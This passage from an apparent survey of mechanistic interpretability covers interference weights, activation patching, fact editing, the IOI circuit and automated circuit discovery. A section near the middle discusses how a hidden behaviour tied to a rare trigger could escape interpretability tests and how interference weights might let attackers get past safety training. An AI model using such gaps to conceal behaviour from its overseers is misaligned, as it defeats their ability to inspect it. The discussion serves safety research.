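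Olah noted in 2023 that weights in superposition can also reinforce one another in useful ways. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) similarly argues that when two features tend to occur together, the overlap between them can strengthen the signal instead of adding noise.

Olah and colleagues later pointed out that the formula can also fail. Suppose a network stores two features in opposite directions along a single line and needs to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both, but the formula adds the two ideal weights and gives 4. When features share a weight like this, the network's weights aren't simply a sum of the intended connections.

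### 100 features in 20 dimensions

The main experiment in "A Toy Model of Interference Weights" was a larger version of the three-feature model. It had 100 features, each active 2% of the time, and compressed them into 20 dimensions before recovering them:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T} W x + b).$$

The matrix $W$ has 2,000 entries, but $U = W^{T} W$ contains 10,000 connections between features. Only the 100 that connect a feature to itself are useful for the task. Olah and colleagues stopped training early because this made the results look more like those from a real one-layer language model that Anthropic had studied.

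They considered two definitions of interference. The first compares the observed weights with ideal ones, meaning roughly those that training would find if it could set every connection between features independently:

$$U = U_{\text{ideal}} + U_{\text{interference}} .$$

The second removes one connection at a time and measures the change in the loss:

$$\Delta L(U_{ij}) = L(U \text{ with } U_{ij} = 0) - L(U) .$$

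The second definition counts a connection as real if removing it makes the loss clearly worse, and as interference if removing it makes no difference or helps. In the three-feature model, setting the −0.5 weight from chess to French to zero never increases the error, so both definitions count it as interference. They give different results for a useful connection with a weight of 0.7 and an ideal weight of 1. The first definition attributes −0.3 to interference, while the second counts the whole connection as real.

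Olah and colleagues then trained a second model from a different random seed and plotted each connection's weight in one model against its weight in the other. The real weights were clearly positive in both models, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. After longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly, while the interference weights became more regular but still didn't match.

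This is good evidence that interference depends on how a particular training run happened to arrange the features. Comparing runs would be harder to use as a general test. Olah and colleagues found that in some versions of the task both runs settled on the same arrangement, so the interference would presumably match too. With two language models, researchers would also have to work out which features correspond.

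If interference weights were always small, researchers could just ignore small weights. Anthropic's one-layer language model had already suggested otherwise. It had a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, and the feature's weights to relevant and irrelevant tokens overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues therefore built a harder toy model, which had to compute

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax - 0.1)$$

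for 128 features squeezed into 16 dimensions. The features came in eight groups of 16, and about a tenth of the possible connections within each group were nonzero. That makes about 205 intended connections out of 16,384. In the trained model, real and interference weights overlapped heavily in size, so no cutoff could separate them.

Olah and colleagues had to search for settings that produced this overlap without other complications, and the full pattern didn't last when they trained the model to convergence. The harder model therefore shows that size can mislead, but not how often it does in practice. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the pattern reliably, but only by holding the matrix that compresses the features fixed and training the rest.

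### Cheap substitutes for the exact tests

The exact tests are impractical for large models because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of features. Anthropic trains transcoders with tens of millions of features, and Olah and colleagues worry that it will eventually need billions. Ten million features have $10^{14}$ possible connections, and a billion have $10^{18}$. The first definition requires storing and optimizing a matrix of that size, and the second requires measuring the loss separately for every entry.

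They compared four scores that take less compute. In the table, $x_j$ is the source feature's activation, $y_i$ is the target feature's activation, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over inputs.

| Heuristic | Score | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | $U_{ij}$ | Large weights are likely to be real |
| Expected attribution | $U_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}[x_j \text{ if } y_i > 0,\ \text{else } 0]$ | So are weights with a large average effect |
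| Target-weighted attribution | $U_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}[x_j y_i]\,/\,\mathbb{E}[y_i]$ | Effects on a strongly active target count for more |
| Frequency | Share of inputs on which both features are active | Weights that often do something are likely to be real |

A weight of 0.8 between two features that never fire together scores higher than a weight of 0.3 on the first score but gets zero on the other three. However, those three can also give zero to an important inhibitory connection, because if one feature always keeps another switched off, the two never fire together.

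To evaluate the heuristics, Olah and colleagues counted a connection as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. They first measured precision (the share of selected connections that are real) and recall (the share of real connections selected). But recall counts a trivial connection the same as a vital one, so they also added up the loss contributions of the connections each heuristic selected. They found the results on this second measure "much more promising".

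Adding up the contributions assumes that connections don't interact. If two connections are redundant, each looks useless when removed alone. Arora and colleagues raised this objection to the harder toy model's evaluation and instead measured the loss after removing many connections at once. Methods that used gradients or learned a ranking of the connections far outperformed the four heuristics. With the best ranking, they could remove enough interference to bring the loss below the intact model's, but they had only 16,384 connections to rank.

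The heuristics also lose some of the advantages of reading weights directly. Golimblevskaia and colleagues point out that target-weighted attribution can differ greatly from the original weights and depends on the texts used to compute it, so it no longer gives a description that holds for every input.

Olah and colleagues wrote that they studied attribution graphs, which show only the features active on one prompt, mainly to avoid interference weights. They suggested that interference "may be the fundamental bottleneck" for analysing the circuits of a whole model. They presented the note as preliminary and asked readers to have low confidence in its claims.

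### An interference weight in a trained transformer

Turner, Wu and Batson followed this up in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, fitted a transcoder to its MLP layer, and multiplied out the connections between tokens, positions, features and logits. This gave 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times the number of parameters in the model.

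In one example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN" in the word ACETYLCHOLINE. On the direct path from token to logit, the largest weight from "IN" goes to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Any effect this weight has on the output makes the predictions worse. The likely cause is that 4,096 tokens share a stream with only 256 dimensions. Bad feature labels can't explain the weight, because it connects one token to another.

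Turner and colleagues gave each weight two scores. Its helpfulness is the change in loss when they remove it, as in the toy model. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the output probabilities, for better or worse. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to the logit of token $j$, they estimate effectiveness as

$$\tfrac12\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\right],$$

where $p_j$ is the probability the model gives that token. If $p_j$ is 0.5, the last factor is 0.25. If $p_j$ is 0.0001, it is about 0.0001, so the same weight counts 2,500 times less. The weight to "utions" scores about a thousand times lower than the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness moves "E" up to second place.

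Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. The largest weights sometimes made sense. For example, a feature for Chinese text promoted pieces of Chinese characters. But a feature that responded mainly to the ends of French and other European words had its largest weights to tokens in Arabic script. Effectiveness was better than size for telling helpful weights from harmful ones. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, though the two kinds were still mixed in the middle of the range.

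Some weights were misleading for other reasons. One feature fires on newlines in code, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. A second path, through attention, almost cancels their effect, so the two paths together give the feature a roughly constant input. Someone who read only the direct weights would think the feature tracks position.

Turner and colleagues found that removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss of 3.38 nats by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The remaining 15% of the 331 million weights is still about 50 million connections for a one-layer model. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, although many of these effects were tiny. About 2.4% of the weights provided 90% of the total helpfulness, but across the whole model that would still be about 8 million connections, nearly three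 times the number of parameters in the original model.

This weakens the case that interference is the main bottleneck. Turner and colleagues concluded that identifying interference weights is "necessary but not sufficient" for reading a whole model's circuits, and that researchers also need better units. For example, if the model treats all tokens from one language alike, a single connection from a language feature might replace thousands of connections from tokens. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference in methods that decompose the parameters. Their two scores also take too much compute to use across most of a frontier model.

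### Whether alignment researchers can ignore them

Olah and colleagues tentatively suggest that alignment researchers can ignore interference weights, or at least that these weights matter much less than real ones. They reason that interference is essentially noise, which training leaves in place but doesn't favour. They add that the claim "warrants serious scrutiny" and that they aren't fully convinced.

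The suggestion is plausible for behaviour that a model has learned and shows regularly. Pursuing an unintended goal across many situations would take many connections working together, and accidental overlaps are unlikely to supply them. Results from the tiny language model give some support, since the harmful effects in the random sample added up to only about 8% of the helpful ones.

But both of these measurements are averages over training text, so they can miss a connection that is decisive only in rare cases. Suppose removing a connection would raise the loss by 1 on one token in a million and have no effect on the rest. Its average contribution is 0.000001, a hundredth of the cutoff in the toy model, so that test would class it as interference. A hidden behaviour that responds to a rare trigger could depend on connections like this.

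The argument is weaker still for inputs unlike the training text. The −0.5 weight between chess and French has no effect unless both features are active, but someone trying to make a model fail can search for such combinations. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. If so, researchers who removed these weights before studying a model could miss the connections that an attacker would use to get past its safety training.

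## Patching activations between two runs of a model

Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations in one run with those from another and measures how the output changes. Researchers can use it without knowing what any weight means, so it works on language models despite superposition and input-dependent attention. The results apply to the prompts researchers choose and depend heavily on that choice.

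### The procedure

Suppose researchers want to know which parts of a model supply "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. Clean run: run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations.
2. Corrupted run: run it on a similar prompt with a different answer, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
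3. Patched run: run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation, such as the output of one attention head, with the saved value from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

The researchers repeat the third run for every head or layer of interest. They usually measure the output by the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome", and put it on a common scale:

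$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} .$$

If the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the patched run, the effect is (1.5 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.7. An effect of 0 means the patch didn't change the logit difference, and 1 means it restored the clean value. The effects of different parts needn't add up to 1, because if one head passes information to another, patching either may restore most of the logit difference.

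The experiment can only find parts that treat the two prompts differently. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the clean prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while pairing it with "Il Colosseo è dentro" shows where the model handles the language. A head that only signals that a place name should come next would do the same on both English prompts, so patching it between them would have no effect.

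### Where the method came from

Activation patching has its own history in the study of causes. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) adapted a statistical method for separating the routes by which a cause produces an effect. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches, and the aspirin patients take for them may affect the disease too. Vig and colleagues treated a change to the prompt as the drug and a neuron or attention head as the aspirin.

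One study of gender bias used activation patching to measure a neuron's indirect effect on a model's choice of pronoun. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was about 13.1. To measure the indirect effect, the study kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it takes for "man". To measure the direct effect, it changed "nurse" to "man" in the prompt but held the neuron at its value for "nurse". On sentences that test whom a pronoun refers to, changing the attention of 10 heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as changing the attention of all 144.

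In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Atticus Geiger and colleagues expressed a hypothesis about a network's algorithm as a simpler causal model. They tested whether the network matches the model by making the same replacement in both, which they call an interchange intervention. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that one layer stores the sum of the first two. If researchers run the network on 1, 2 and 4 but insert that layer's activation from a run on 5, 3 and 1, it should output 8 + 4 = 12. This test is demanding because the network must produce a specific new answer, while many patching experiments only check whether the output changes. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) later brought activation patching and many related methods into one mathematical framework.

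### Restoring a behaviour or breaking it

The Eiffel Tower experiment puts clean activations into a corrupted run to see which ones restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising. Researchers can also put corrupted activations into a clean run to see which ones disrupt the answer, which they call noising. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary for it.

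The two can give opposite results. In the table, A and B are parts of a model that together determine the output. Both are on (1) in the clean run and off (0) in the corrupted run.

| Mechanism | Restore A in the corrupted run | Corrupt A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| A and B are both needed | Output stays at 0, since B is still off | Output falls to 0 |
| Either A or B is enough | Output rises to 1 | Output stays at 1, since B is still on |

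Restoring parts of a model one at a time would miss a pair of parts when the behavior needs both. Corrupting parts one at a time would miss the pair when either part is enough. Both cases occur in transformers, where a later head may need the output of an earlier one, and backup heads can take over when another head is removed.

Restoring a late activation can also make a circuit look smaller than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its saved activation reflects the clean words and the head's output. Corrupting one part at a time would reveal that the words, the head and the neuron are all part of the circuit.

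### What to insert instead

Ablation removes a part's contribution, but researchers must choose what to put in its place. Suppose a head writes 9, 10 and 11 in some direction on three prompts. Zero ablation replaces all three values with 0. This removes the differences between prompts, but also a constant of about 10 that later layers may depend on. Mean ablation replaces each value with 10, which removes only the differences. Resampling uses the value from another prompt, such as 11 in place of 9.

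*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites examples of circuits research that replaces activations with zeros, with averages, and with activations from another prompt (resampling). Some researchers prefer resampling because zeros and averages can be far from any activation the model produces. For instance, if a head's output is always either (1, 0) or (0, 1), it is never the average, (0.5, 0.5). But resampling also inserts information from the other prompt. If that information favours a wrong answer, the measured damage includes its effect as well as the effect of losing the original information.

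### Patching a single path

Replacing a head's output can affect every later layer, so ordinary patching doesn't show how the effect reaches the output. Path patching restricts the change to chosen connections. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced a version that measures how a sending head directly affects a receiver, such as a later head's query:

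1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output taken from the second prompt. Hold every other head's output at its original value, let the MLP layers recompute, and record what the receiver computes.
3. Run the original prompt once more, replace only the receiver's value with the recorded one, and let everything after it recompute.

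The change in the final output measures the effect of the route from sender to receiver that passes through no other attention head. This measurement can distinguish a head that acts on the output through a second head from one that acts directly while the second head amplifies its signal. Ordinary patching could give the same result in both cases.

*Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* extended the method to any set of paths. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes this version as treating the network as an arbitrary computational graph. Path patching measures what difference a connection between components makes on particular prompts, whereas virtual weights show what the connection could carry on any input.

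### Tracing and editing facts

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a form of patching they called causal tracing to study where a model recalls facts. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they corrupted the run by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". They then restored clean activations at different layers and positions to see which would bring back the answer "Seattle".

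The experiment tested 1,000 facts on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only up to 1.6.

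In a follow-up test, Meng and colleagues restored an early layer's activation at the subject's last token but held the later MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer had an effect, while holding attention outputs fixed made no comparable difference. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject at its last token, and that attention later copies those facts to the end of the prompt.

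They went on to edit the weights with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats an MLP layer's output matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value vector for each key vector. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they chose a key $k_*$ that represents the Space Needle and a value $v_*$ that leads the model to answer "Paris". They then changed the matrix to

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T},$$

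where $C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary text, and $\Lambda$ is a vector chosen so that $\hat W k_* = v_*$. On a test of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the requested answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% before editing.

The success of these edits does not show that tracing had found where facts are stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing results with edit success for 652 facts in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. If tracing located the right weights, edits should work best at the layers where it found a fact. But at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

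Hase and colleagues found that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they also found no useful relationship between tracing results and editing success when they used other editing methods and other measures of success. They then designed an editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible. Tracing predicted success somewhat on this task, but always choosing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

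These results show that an edit can override a fact at a layer that tracing didn't pick out. This undermines editing as evidence that middle MLP layers help to recall facts in ordinary runs, but it doesn't refute that claim.

### The circuit for indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues used patching to trace a whole circuit in GPT-2 small. The circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI), such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A simple algorithm can do this by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the other. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3% of cases, and the average difference across all cases was 3.56.

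For the corrupted prompts, "Interpretability in the Wild" replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name appeared twice. The paper worked backwards from the output, using path patching to find first the heads that directly affected the logits, then the heads that affected those heads, and so on. It identified 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Apparent role | Where path patching found them |
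|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" from the last position and copy it | Direct paths to the logits |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to | Direct paths to the logits |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" | Paths to the name movers' queries |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first | Paths to the S-inhibition heads' values and keys |
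| Induction heads | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first | Paths to the S-inhibition heads' values and keys |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record "John" at the position after it | Paths to the induction heads' keys |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over when the name movers are removed | Direct paths to the logits, after that removal |

Path patching showed which heads mattered but not what they did, so Wang and colleagues inferred their roles from attention patterns and further experiments. The name movers, for instance, gave "Mary" an average of 59% of their attention, and the more attention they gave a name, the more they raised its logit.

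The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) could tell the name movers which name to avoid, which position to avoid, or both. To separate these signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with those from prompts that changed only the name, only the position, or both. The resulting logit differences roughly followed

$$2.31\,P + 0.99\,T .$$

$P$ is 1 if the position signal is the original one and −1 if it is reversed. $T$ is defined the same way for the name signal, except that it is 0 if the signal is for an unrelated name. When both signals were reversed, the formula predicted −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model now preferred "John". The position signal had a larger effect than the name signal.

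The position signal came from the duplicate token heads and, more surprisingly, the induction heads. An induction head at the second "John" would normally promote "went", the word after the first "John". In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John", so a label based on what a head does elsewhere would have been misleading.

Wang and colleagues also inspected some weights. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix, and converted the result to logits. The same name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases for each name mover, but in under 20% for an average head. When they reversed the sign of the OV matrix, the figure was 98% for the negative name movers. This supports the claim that the heads copy names in general, though the input came from a run of the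 model rather than from the weights alone, and the test doesn't show when a head will attend to a name.

Their explanation of the earlier heads relies much more on interventions and attention patterns. For lack of time, they didn't check whether the duplicate token heads' QK matrices match identical tokens, or whether their OV matrices copy positions. They also left out the weight analysis that Elhage and colleagues applied to induction heads. The circuit contains no MLP layers, although the model could no longer do the task when they removed every MLP layer after the first.

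The circuit did suggest a way to make the model fail. If GPT-2 detects the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added "Mary had a good day" between the mention of the store and John's gift, and the model then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time. They acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

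### How the setup changes the result

Zhang and Nanda repeated parts of both studies with different corruptions and measures. For factual recall, they compared Meng and colleagues' random noise with replacing the subject with another, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. Noise produced a clear peak in the MLP layers around layer 16, but the peak was barely visible with swapped subjects. Across settings, the peaks were two to five times as high with noise as with swaps.

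Meng and colleagues also restored several neighbouring MLP layers at once. Zhang and Nanda found that this typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the effects of patching the same layers separately. A sharp peak may therefore reflect several layers working together.

One experiment on the indirect object identification (IOI) task corrupted the second "John" and patched one head at a time. Measured by the probability of the correct name, swapping in another name detected one of the three name movers and three of the four S-inhibition heads. Adding noise instead detected none of the name movers and two of the S-inhibition heads. When the first "John" and "Mary" were corrupted instead, nearly every method found all three name movers.

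Noise seems to disrupt the model as well as remove information. The name movers gave the correct name 58% of their attention on clean prompts. With noise, they gave the two names 26% and 21%. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered all of the logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swaps wherever possible.

Heimersheim and Nanda also advise against measuring effects by probability, because it can hide heads that work against the correct answer. If corruption has already reduced the answer's probability to 0.03, restoring such a head can lower it by at most 0.03. The logit difference has no such floor, but it can give false positives. In the earlier example, a patch that damaged the model until it favoured neither city would bring the logit difference from −2 to 0. Its effect would be (0 + 2) / 5 = 0.4, even though it restored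 no knowledge of the Eiffel Tower. They suggest checking the two logits separately.

### Patching one direction

A head or layer may carry many features, so researchers sometimes patch a single direction $v$ of length 1 and leave the rest of the activation alone. If $h$ is the activation in the current run and $h'$ is the one from the other run, the patched activation is

$$h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v .$$

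Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from Geiger and colleagues, uses gradient descent to find a direction that produces the intended change in output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that such a direction can produce this change by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

They illustrated this with a network that outputs its input. For an input $x$, its three hidden units are $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third. The table shows the results of patching activations from a run on 5 into a run on 1.

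| What they patch | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between the first and second units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching the halfway direction uses the variation in the first unit to switch on the second. This produces the output the researchers wanted, although neither unit normally helps to produce it. There are many ways for this to happen in MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer's output matrix maps 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activations have no effect on later layers.

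Makelov and colleagues looked for an example in the IOI circuit. They searched an MLP layer between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, where Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution. Patching the whole layer didn't reduce the logit difference, but patching a direction found with DAS reduced it by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same test, with reductions of 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after it.

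They also showed that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one edit of the weights. Editing a layer that doesn't store the fact could therefore still succeed through a normally dormant route, which may explain what Hase and colleagues found.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They argued that natural activations usually vary in some directions that later weights ignore, so even a good explanation will include a part with no effect. When they removed that part from the third unit's direction in the toy network, patching the rest gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5. If such a drop indicates an illusion, even the direction that really carries the signal would count as one.

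That calculation depends on the length of the remaining direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1. Rescaling the remaining direction to length 1 gives hidden units of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5 again. The same happens with the misleading direction, so the test doesn't distinguish the two directions in this tiny network. Makelov and colleagues noted that the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the hidden layer would swap the two directions' roles.

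Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The direction in the MLP layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues consider a 46.7% shift significant because circuits often combine several contributions, and three of that size would reverse the answer. In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues pointed out that this training might have produced a direction that only returns the answer from the other prompt.

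### Unnatural activations and current practice

Even when both prompts are ordinary, a patched run can contain a combination of activations that the model otherwise never produces. Suppose two units always have the values (1, 0) or (0, 1). Patching the first unit's value from a run with one pair into a run with the other gives (0, 0) or (1, 1). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proved that, for most shapes a set of natural activations can have, exchanging individual coordinates will eventually produce unnatural activations. Some of these are harmless, but others may activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use.

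Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by adding hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't change the models' answers. Switching them off showed which successful patches had depended on them. On a task about gendered pronouns, DAS often found the hidden pathways. When they trained DAS with pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on those pathways.

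One safeguard is to measure how far a patched activation is from ordinary ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags patches this way, using Mahalanobis distance. Liu and Chen found that this measure performed inconsistently across models and tasks. Distance to the nearest natural activation did worse than chance on the pronoun task.

They had more success checking what happened after the patch. They kept later neurons within their usual ranges and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This worked well when the hidden pathway pushed neurons outside those ranges, but much less reliably when only the combination of values was unusual.

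In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual ranges. This gives some support to Wu and colleagues' doubts about how often the problem occurs, though the check could have missed unusual combinations. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on a grammar task depended on such neurons, in an experiment that barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Researchers should be most suspicious of directions found by optimization, because the search can select any route that produces the desired answer.

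Researchers now expect several kinds of evidence for a circuit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends showing that patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the results hold on new prompts. It also recommends patching unrelated activations as a control. In large models, researchers can use gradients to estimate which parts are worth patching.

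The IOI task remains a common test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it to study why GPT-2 small gets some prompts wrong. But the IOI circuit is now so well known that it makes a poor test of whether an AI agent can discover circuits for itself. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 described the circuit's main classes of heads when asked, though it misattributed the work to Anthropic.

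## Searching for circuits automatically and testing what is found

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by patching some paths and using the results to decide what to patch next. Much of this work is repetitive, and researchers soon wrote programs to do it. These programs will return a subgraph for almost any task, so researchers also need ways to tell whether the subgraph explains anything.

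### Pruning one edge at a time

Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. A researcher still chooses the behaviour, the prompts and the units of analysis, such as attention heads and MLP layers, and ACDC then automates the patching.

It treats the model as a graph. Each head or MLP layer is a node, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that can read its output from the residual stream. Removing an edge means giving the later node the earlier node's output from a corrupted prompt, while leaving the earlier node's other edges alone. The search works as follows:

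1. Start with the full graph $G$ as the current circuit $H$.
2. Go through the nodes from the output back to the input.
3. At each node, remove one incoming edge and measure how far the circuit's predictions are from the full model's.
4. If the removal made little difference, leave the edge out permanently. Otherwise, put it back. Then try the next edge.

"Little difference" means that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau ,$$

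where $H_{\text{new}}$ is the circuit without the edge. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit.

ACDC needs a separate forward pass for every edge (*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, 2024), and GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used about 736 GPU-hours to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models, the largest of which has only 1.4 billion parameters.

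The result of each test depends on which edges ACDC has already removed. Suppose a model has two heads, either of which is enough to produce the right answer. ACDC removes the head it tests first, because the second still works, and then keeps the second. The order of testing therefore determines which head appears in the circuit. Conmy and colleagues found one case in their experiments where the order affected the results.

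"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" tests ACDC on circuits that people had already found. In one task, GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand, and it recovered all five types of component in the known circuit. On the IOI task, one run returned only heads from the known circuit. But ACDC missed the negative name movers, which lower the correct name's logit, unless it used KL divergence with a very small threshold.

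The results also depended heavily on the settings. Conmy and colleagues measured how well ACDC separated the edges in a known circuit from the rest by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and about 0.5 for random guessing. On IOI, ACDC scored 0.87 with KL divergence and corrupted activations, 0.59 with the logit difference instead of KL divergence, and 0.54 with KL divergence and zeros instead of corrupted activations. But zeros gave perfect recovery on two tiny transformers built to run a known program, where corrupted activations had done poorly. Someone studying an unfamiliar behaviour has no known circuit to check the settings against.

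### Estimating every patch at once

Neel Nanda proposed a much cheaper method, attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate what each patch would do. Let $e$ be the activation passing along one edge, and let $L(e)$ be the metric when the edge carries $e$ and the rest of the model runs as usual. Activation patching measures $L(e_{\text{corr}}) - L(e_{\text{clean}})$ by running the model with the corrupted value. Attribution patching replaces the curve $L$ with its tangent at the clean value:

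$$L(e_{\text{corr}}) - L(e_{\text{clean}}) \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{T}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\bigg|_{e = e_{\text{clean}}} .$$

If corruption lowers an activation from 3 to 1, and the metric rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation, the estimated effect is −2 × 0.5 = −1.

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, reduces the computation needed. One backward pass gives the derivative of the metric with respect to every activation in the model. That pass and one forward pass on each prompt are enough to score every edge, however many there are.

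Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied attribution patching to edges and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). They ranked edges by the size of their scores and kept the top ones. EAP recovered the known circuit better than ACDC on two of three tasks, and ACDC did better on the third.

The estimates weren't very accurate. On a task about completing Python documentation, the scores explained only 27% of the variance in the effects of real patches. When Syed and colleagues examined some outlying edges by moving the activation toward its corrupted value, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the tangent overestimated the effect.

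EAP can beat ACDC even though it estimates the effects of patching poorly and ACDC measures them directly. One reason may be that EAP only has to rank the important edges above the rest, which doesn't require accurate estimates. Another is that the known circuits are imperfect. The people who found them may have missed some edges and included others that don't matter, so matching them is only rough evidence of success. Syed and colleagues got better results by running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges.

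### When the gradient is nearly zero

A tangent can also badly underestimate an effect. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two tokens. On the clean prompt, the right token's score is 6 higher than the other's, so it gets 99.75% of the attention. On the corrupted prompt, its score is 2 lower than the other's, and its share falls to 12%.

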